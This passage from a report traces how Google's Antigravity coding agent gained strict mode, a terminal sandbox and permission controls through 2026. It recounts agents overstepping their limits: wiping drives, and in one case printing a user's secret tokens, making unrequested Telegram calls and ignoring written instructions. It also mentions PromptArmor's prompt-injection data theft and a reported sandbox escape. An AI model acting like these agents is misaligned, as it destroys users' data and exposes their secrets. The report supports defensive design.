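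Google therefore bears more of the responsibility for the size of these losses. Almost nobody wants a coding agent to erase an entire drive, so refusing to do so would rarely inconvenience users, even in Turbo mode. This safeguard also had a well-known precedent in the standard Linux version of the equivalent command, rm, which has refused by default to delete the root directory since 2006.

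## New restrictions and wider autonomy, December 2025 to December 2026

Google added Antigravity's first stricter setting on 8 December 2025, less than three weeks after launch. Over the next year, the company added more ways to restrict the agents and also let them do more work without supervision. Users had to turn on the strongest restrictions themselves.

### Secure Mode becomes strict mode

Google called the new setting Secure Mode. It required a person to review everything the agent did, so the agent no longer decided when to ask. Google renamed it strict mode in February 2026, according to FindTube's *Antigravity 2.0 Just Changed AI Coding Forever*, a video that goes through Google's changelog. That month's update also fixed a bug in which reverting a conversation could delete files the agent had edited. This may well be the Undo bug that two users had reported on Google's forum.

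Strict mode's checks did not cover one of Antigravity's built-in tools. The security company Pillar Security reported the flaw on 6 January, Google fixed it on 28 February, and Pillar disclosed it in April.

On 7 April, Google introduced a unified permission system for the agents. Version 2.1.1, released on 22 June, extended strict mode to some sensitive folders inside a project, such as the one that holds its editor settings. The agent now had to ask before opening them, according to a reply in the forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*. The user who started the thread was annoyed that Gemini would no longer run a security check on their own code.

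### A sandbox, with Windows last

Between January and March 2026, Google added a sandbox for terminal commands, first on macOS and then on Linux. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, and the operating system enforces those limits. DeepakNess, in *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here*, quotes Google's description of it as "kernel-level isolation" (the kernel is the core of the operating system). The sandbox was off by default.

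Both drive deletions happened on Windows, where Antigravity had no sandbox at first. In early 2026, a bug made Antigravity try to run Windows users' commands through the macOS sandbox program, which doesn't exist on Windows, so every command failed. One user in *[BUG] Windows* traced the problem to strict mode. From version 1.21.6, commands failed with a message that Windows didn't support sandboxing. A user in *Error executing cascade step* found the likely reason in Google's documentation: strict mode automatically turns on the sandbox and blocks network access.

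For weeks, strict mode, Google's safest setting, was close to unusable on Windows. Several people got their commands working again by switching it off, but this didn't help everyone. One user had to paste each command into PowerShell by hand and report the result back, so they could no longer leave the agent running while they did other work.

Google probably added a sandbox for Windows to Antigravity between 19 May and 10 June 2026, apparently without announcing it. In *Antigravity breaks Discord and system permissions*, a user who had reinstalled Windows just after Google's I/O conference in May found that Antigravity had changed the permissions of a folder that holds installed programs, adding an entry for AppContainer, a Windows feature for isolating programs. NewReleases' *github google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.0.7*, a copy of Google's release notes that was online by 10 June, lists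 a fix for network problems in the Windows sandbox.

That was about six months after Tassos lost the contents of his D drive and before the C drive deletion of 21 July. The user in the July case reported using the default configuration, in which the sandbox was probably off.

Some of the delay had a technical cause. OpenAI, which built a Windows sandbox for its own coding agent, Codex, explains that Windows lacks the suitable tools that come with macOS and Linux. Google's version also caused new problems. Its altered permissions stopped Discord and some other programs from starting, and one person gave up on Windows and installed Ubuntu. *[CRITICAL][BUG] Gemini in Sandbox Fails to Run or Acess env Variables* describes permission entries that piled up until the agent couldn't run even the simplest command. The user wrote a cleanup script and had to keep running it. People will turn off a sandbox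 that causes problems like these and lose its protection.

### What a sandbox can stop

An instruction to be careful is just more text in a model's input, and the model may still misjudge a command or follow a planted instruction instead. A sandbox doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A command can delete a file only through the kernel, which checks the sandbox's limits and can block the deletion. *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for the competing editor Zed, says the protection "does not rely on an agent following a particular set of instructions". In OpenAI's version, the same limits apply to any program that a command starts, so an agent can't escape them by opening one command shell from another.

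If a quoting error changes the target of a deletion to the root of the drive, a person approving the command could easily miss it. But the kernel checks the files the command actually tries to delete, and would block the deletion of anything outside the folders the sandbox allows. The sandbox would have saved Tassos's photos, as long as they were outside the project folder.

He could still have lost the project, because even a sandboxed agent has to be able to change files in the workspace. For the same reason, a sandbox would not have helped the user whose agent emptied dozens of source files there. That user restored the project from Git, which keeps its history in a folder called .git. According to Google's *Antigravity CLI Changelog*, version 1.0.9 of the command-line tool added this folder to the sandbox's list of dangerous paths to prevent destructive changes to it.

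Data theft is harder to stop. If a project contains a password file, a command inside the sandbox can usually read it. Blocking network access would keep the command from sending the password anywhere, but would also keep the agent from downloading a software library, which even the small photo application in the earlier example needed. *Understanding the Terminal Sandbox for AI Agents* describes the sandbox and its network access as two separate settings, so a user may well turn on the sandbox and leave network access open.

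The sandbox checks where data is going but not whether it is secret, so it lets a password through if the user has allowed a connection to a trusted site through which an attacker can receive data. PromptArmor's attack wouldn't have needed an allowed connection from the terminal, because it sent the data out through the browser subagent, and Google's sandbox applies to terminal commands. Strict mode's human review might have caught that attack if the user had read the address before approving it.

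Lisichkin (2026) reported on 20 July in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1* that an agent could escape the macOS version of the sandbox.

Even so, a sandbox makes approvals more useful because fewer are needed. The command-line tool has a mode that runs commands in the sandbox without asking and requests approval only when a command needs to run outside it. This is a good answer to the complaint that people stop reading prompts after the first few hours, but it only works if the sandbox is on. Until version 1.0.6, a bug could leave the sandbox option without effect when a script ran the tool non-interactively, with nobody watching.

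### Antigravity 2.0

Google released Antigravity 2.0 on 19 May 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *With expanded Antigravity platform, Google accelerates agent-native software development* (2026) reported that day. The new version was a desktop application that replaced the Agent Manager and ran without a code editor. The original editor became a separate product, the Antigravity IDE. Google also released a command-line tool and a software development kit for building custom agents.

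In the new application, users can run several agents in parallel, define their own subagents for particular kinds of work, and schedule tasks to run in the background. According to Google's tutorial, a scheduled task can be as simple as a daily reminder of a 6 pm meeting, but it can also call outside tools. In the IDE, users can use the /goal command to tell the agent to keep working until it has finished the task.

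These features don't fit well with approvals. A scheduled agent that needs permission overnight has to wait until someone wakes up, unless the user already gave permission. Users who want the work done by morning will be tempted to give it in advance.

Google gave users finer control over what they allow. A project in 2.0 can contain several folders and has its own permissions, including which web addresses the agent may open, which MCP tools it may call and whether the user reviews its commands and file access. A developer could let an agent read bug reports from strangers in one project and keep the company's customer database out of that project. Meta's Rule of Two recommends this kind of separation, but the developer has to set it up.

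Some users found the new version too cautious. In *AntiGravity AllowList doesn't work*, a developer on the default settings complained that it asked about every command, even those they had told it to always allow. Turbo mode stopped the prompts, but the developer described it as permission to "destroy my computer" and sometimes used it in a virtual machine for safety. A broken allow list is a security problem because it pushes people toward the setting with the fewest checks.

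Others wanted to see more command output. *Hiding the terminal in Antigravity 2.0 wasn't "simplification." It was abandoning engineers* criticizes 2.0 for replacing the raw output of background commands with a short summary. The author wanted that output for debugging, but a developer might also first notice there that a command is deleting the wrong files.

### Exposed secrets under "Always Accept"

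*Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a post on Google's forum, describes an incident in which an agent exposed a user's passwords. The user gave the approximate date as 2 August 2026, which is wrong because the post was already up in late July. Someone replied that 2 August was still about a week away.

The user had asked for a small repair to a program that posts listings on the messaging service Telegram. The agent was supposed to fix some garbled text, change three button labels and add tests. The user had told it not to start a broad audit and to send any test message only to one designated place. The approval mode was Always Accept.

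According to the user, the agent read a file of secrets and printed the access tokens for the program's Telegram bots. It then used the tokens to make real requests to Telegram and tried to send messages to several chats. It had also started preparing a release when the user stopped it and began replacing the tokens.

No attacker appears in this account. The agent may have been testing its repair and gone much too far. The evidence is one person's description, without the session log they offered to provide, and someone else tried to reproduce the behaviour and couldn't. The wrong date also weakens the account, but it is plausible because PromptArmor had already seen an agent print a secrets file from the terminal.

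It also shows a limit of sandboxing. The agent needed access to Telegram to send the one permitted test message, and a limit on network addresses can't allow one chat and block the others. The user's written instructions specified which chat was allowed, but the agent ignored them. A prompt before each command would probably have helped more, but there was none under Always Accept.

### From October to December 2026

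By autumn, Google was releasing a new version every few days. Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows the restrictions and the new freedoms arriving side by side:

- **7 October:** Scheduled tasks become "automations", which users can also start on demand. The application groups the agent's edits, commands and file reads into one collapsible row.
- **12 October:** A permissions picker appears in the message box.
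- **29 October:** Users can add plugins from companies such as Notion and Stripe.
- **3 November:** Google starts rolling out remote agents, which run conversations in the cloud. It completes the rollout six days later.
- **9 November:** The browser agent has to ask before it downloads a file. A new layout offers a simpler interface for research, writing and everyday tasks.

The download prompt closes an obvious gap that had already let one user's agent download an unknown file. Remote agents could also reduce the risk of another wiped drive, since an agent in the cloud presumably has no direct access to the user's disk. It can still do damage through any account or service the user connects to it.

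The new layout brings in more people who, like Tassos, are not developers. Good defaults matter more to them than a long list of settings.

By December, Antigravity offered Gemini 4 models and a /teamwork command with independent checkers. Separate checkers are an improvement because, at launch, the agent that did the work also produced the evidence that it was correct. But a checker that reviews only finished work cannot prevent a deletion, and if it runs on a similar model, it may make the same mistakes.

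The Google Cloud plugin instead holds changes that would cost money until the user approves them. These approval prompts should be rare enough for people to read, like the ones a Cursor user had proposed for deleting whole folders.

### The defaults, a year apart

The defaults had become stricter by late 2026, at least for terminal commands. Google had earlier recommended letting the agent decide, but by spring 2026 an installation guide on GitHub, based on Google's tutorial, listed review-driven development as the recommended choice. Google's later tutorial for the IDE still recommends it. By default, the command-line tool requests review before running a command, according to Google's Chinese-language tutorial *親自體驗 Antigravity CLI*. Since July, the tool has also shown users each change to a file before saving it, according to NewReleases' *github google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.1.0*.

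The table combines information from these guides and the release notes. The entries for the command-line tool and the sandbox are based on descriptions from mid-2026, so Google may since have changed some of what they describe.

| Restriction | November 2025 | Late 2026 | On by default in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for terminal commands | The agent decides when to ask | The user reviews commands | Yes in the command-line tool; recommended during setup in the IDE |
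| Approval for file edits in the workspace | None | The command-line tool shows each change first | Yes, in the command-line tool |
| Approval for browser use | None for sites on the allowlist | The desktop application asks before the agent connects to Chrome | Yes |
| Approval for browser downloads | None | The browser agent asks first | Yes |
| Limits on MCP tools | The user can switch off individual tools | The user can also choose tools for each project | Optional |
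| Terminal sandbox | None | Available on macOS, Linux and Windows | Optional; strict mode turns it on |
| Blocked network access for commands | None | Part of strict mode | Optional |
| Human review of all agent actions | Available as review-driven development | Part of strict mode | Optional |

If PromptArmor repeated its test in the IDE and again accepted the recommended choices, it would probably have to approve the command that printed the credentials. The sandbox would protect someone in Tassos's position better than a prompt would, but that person would still have to know it exists and turn it on.
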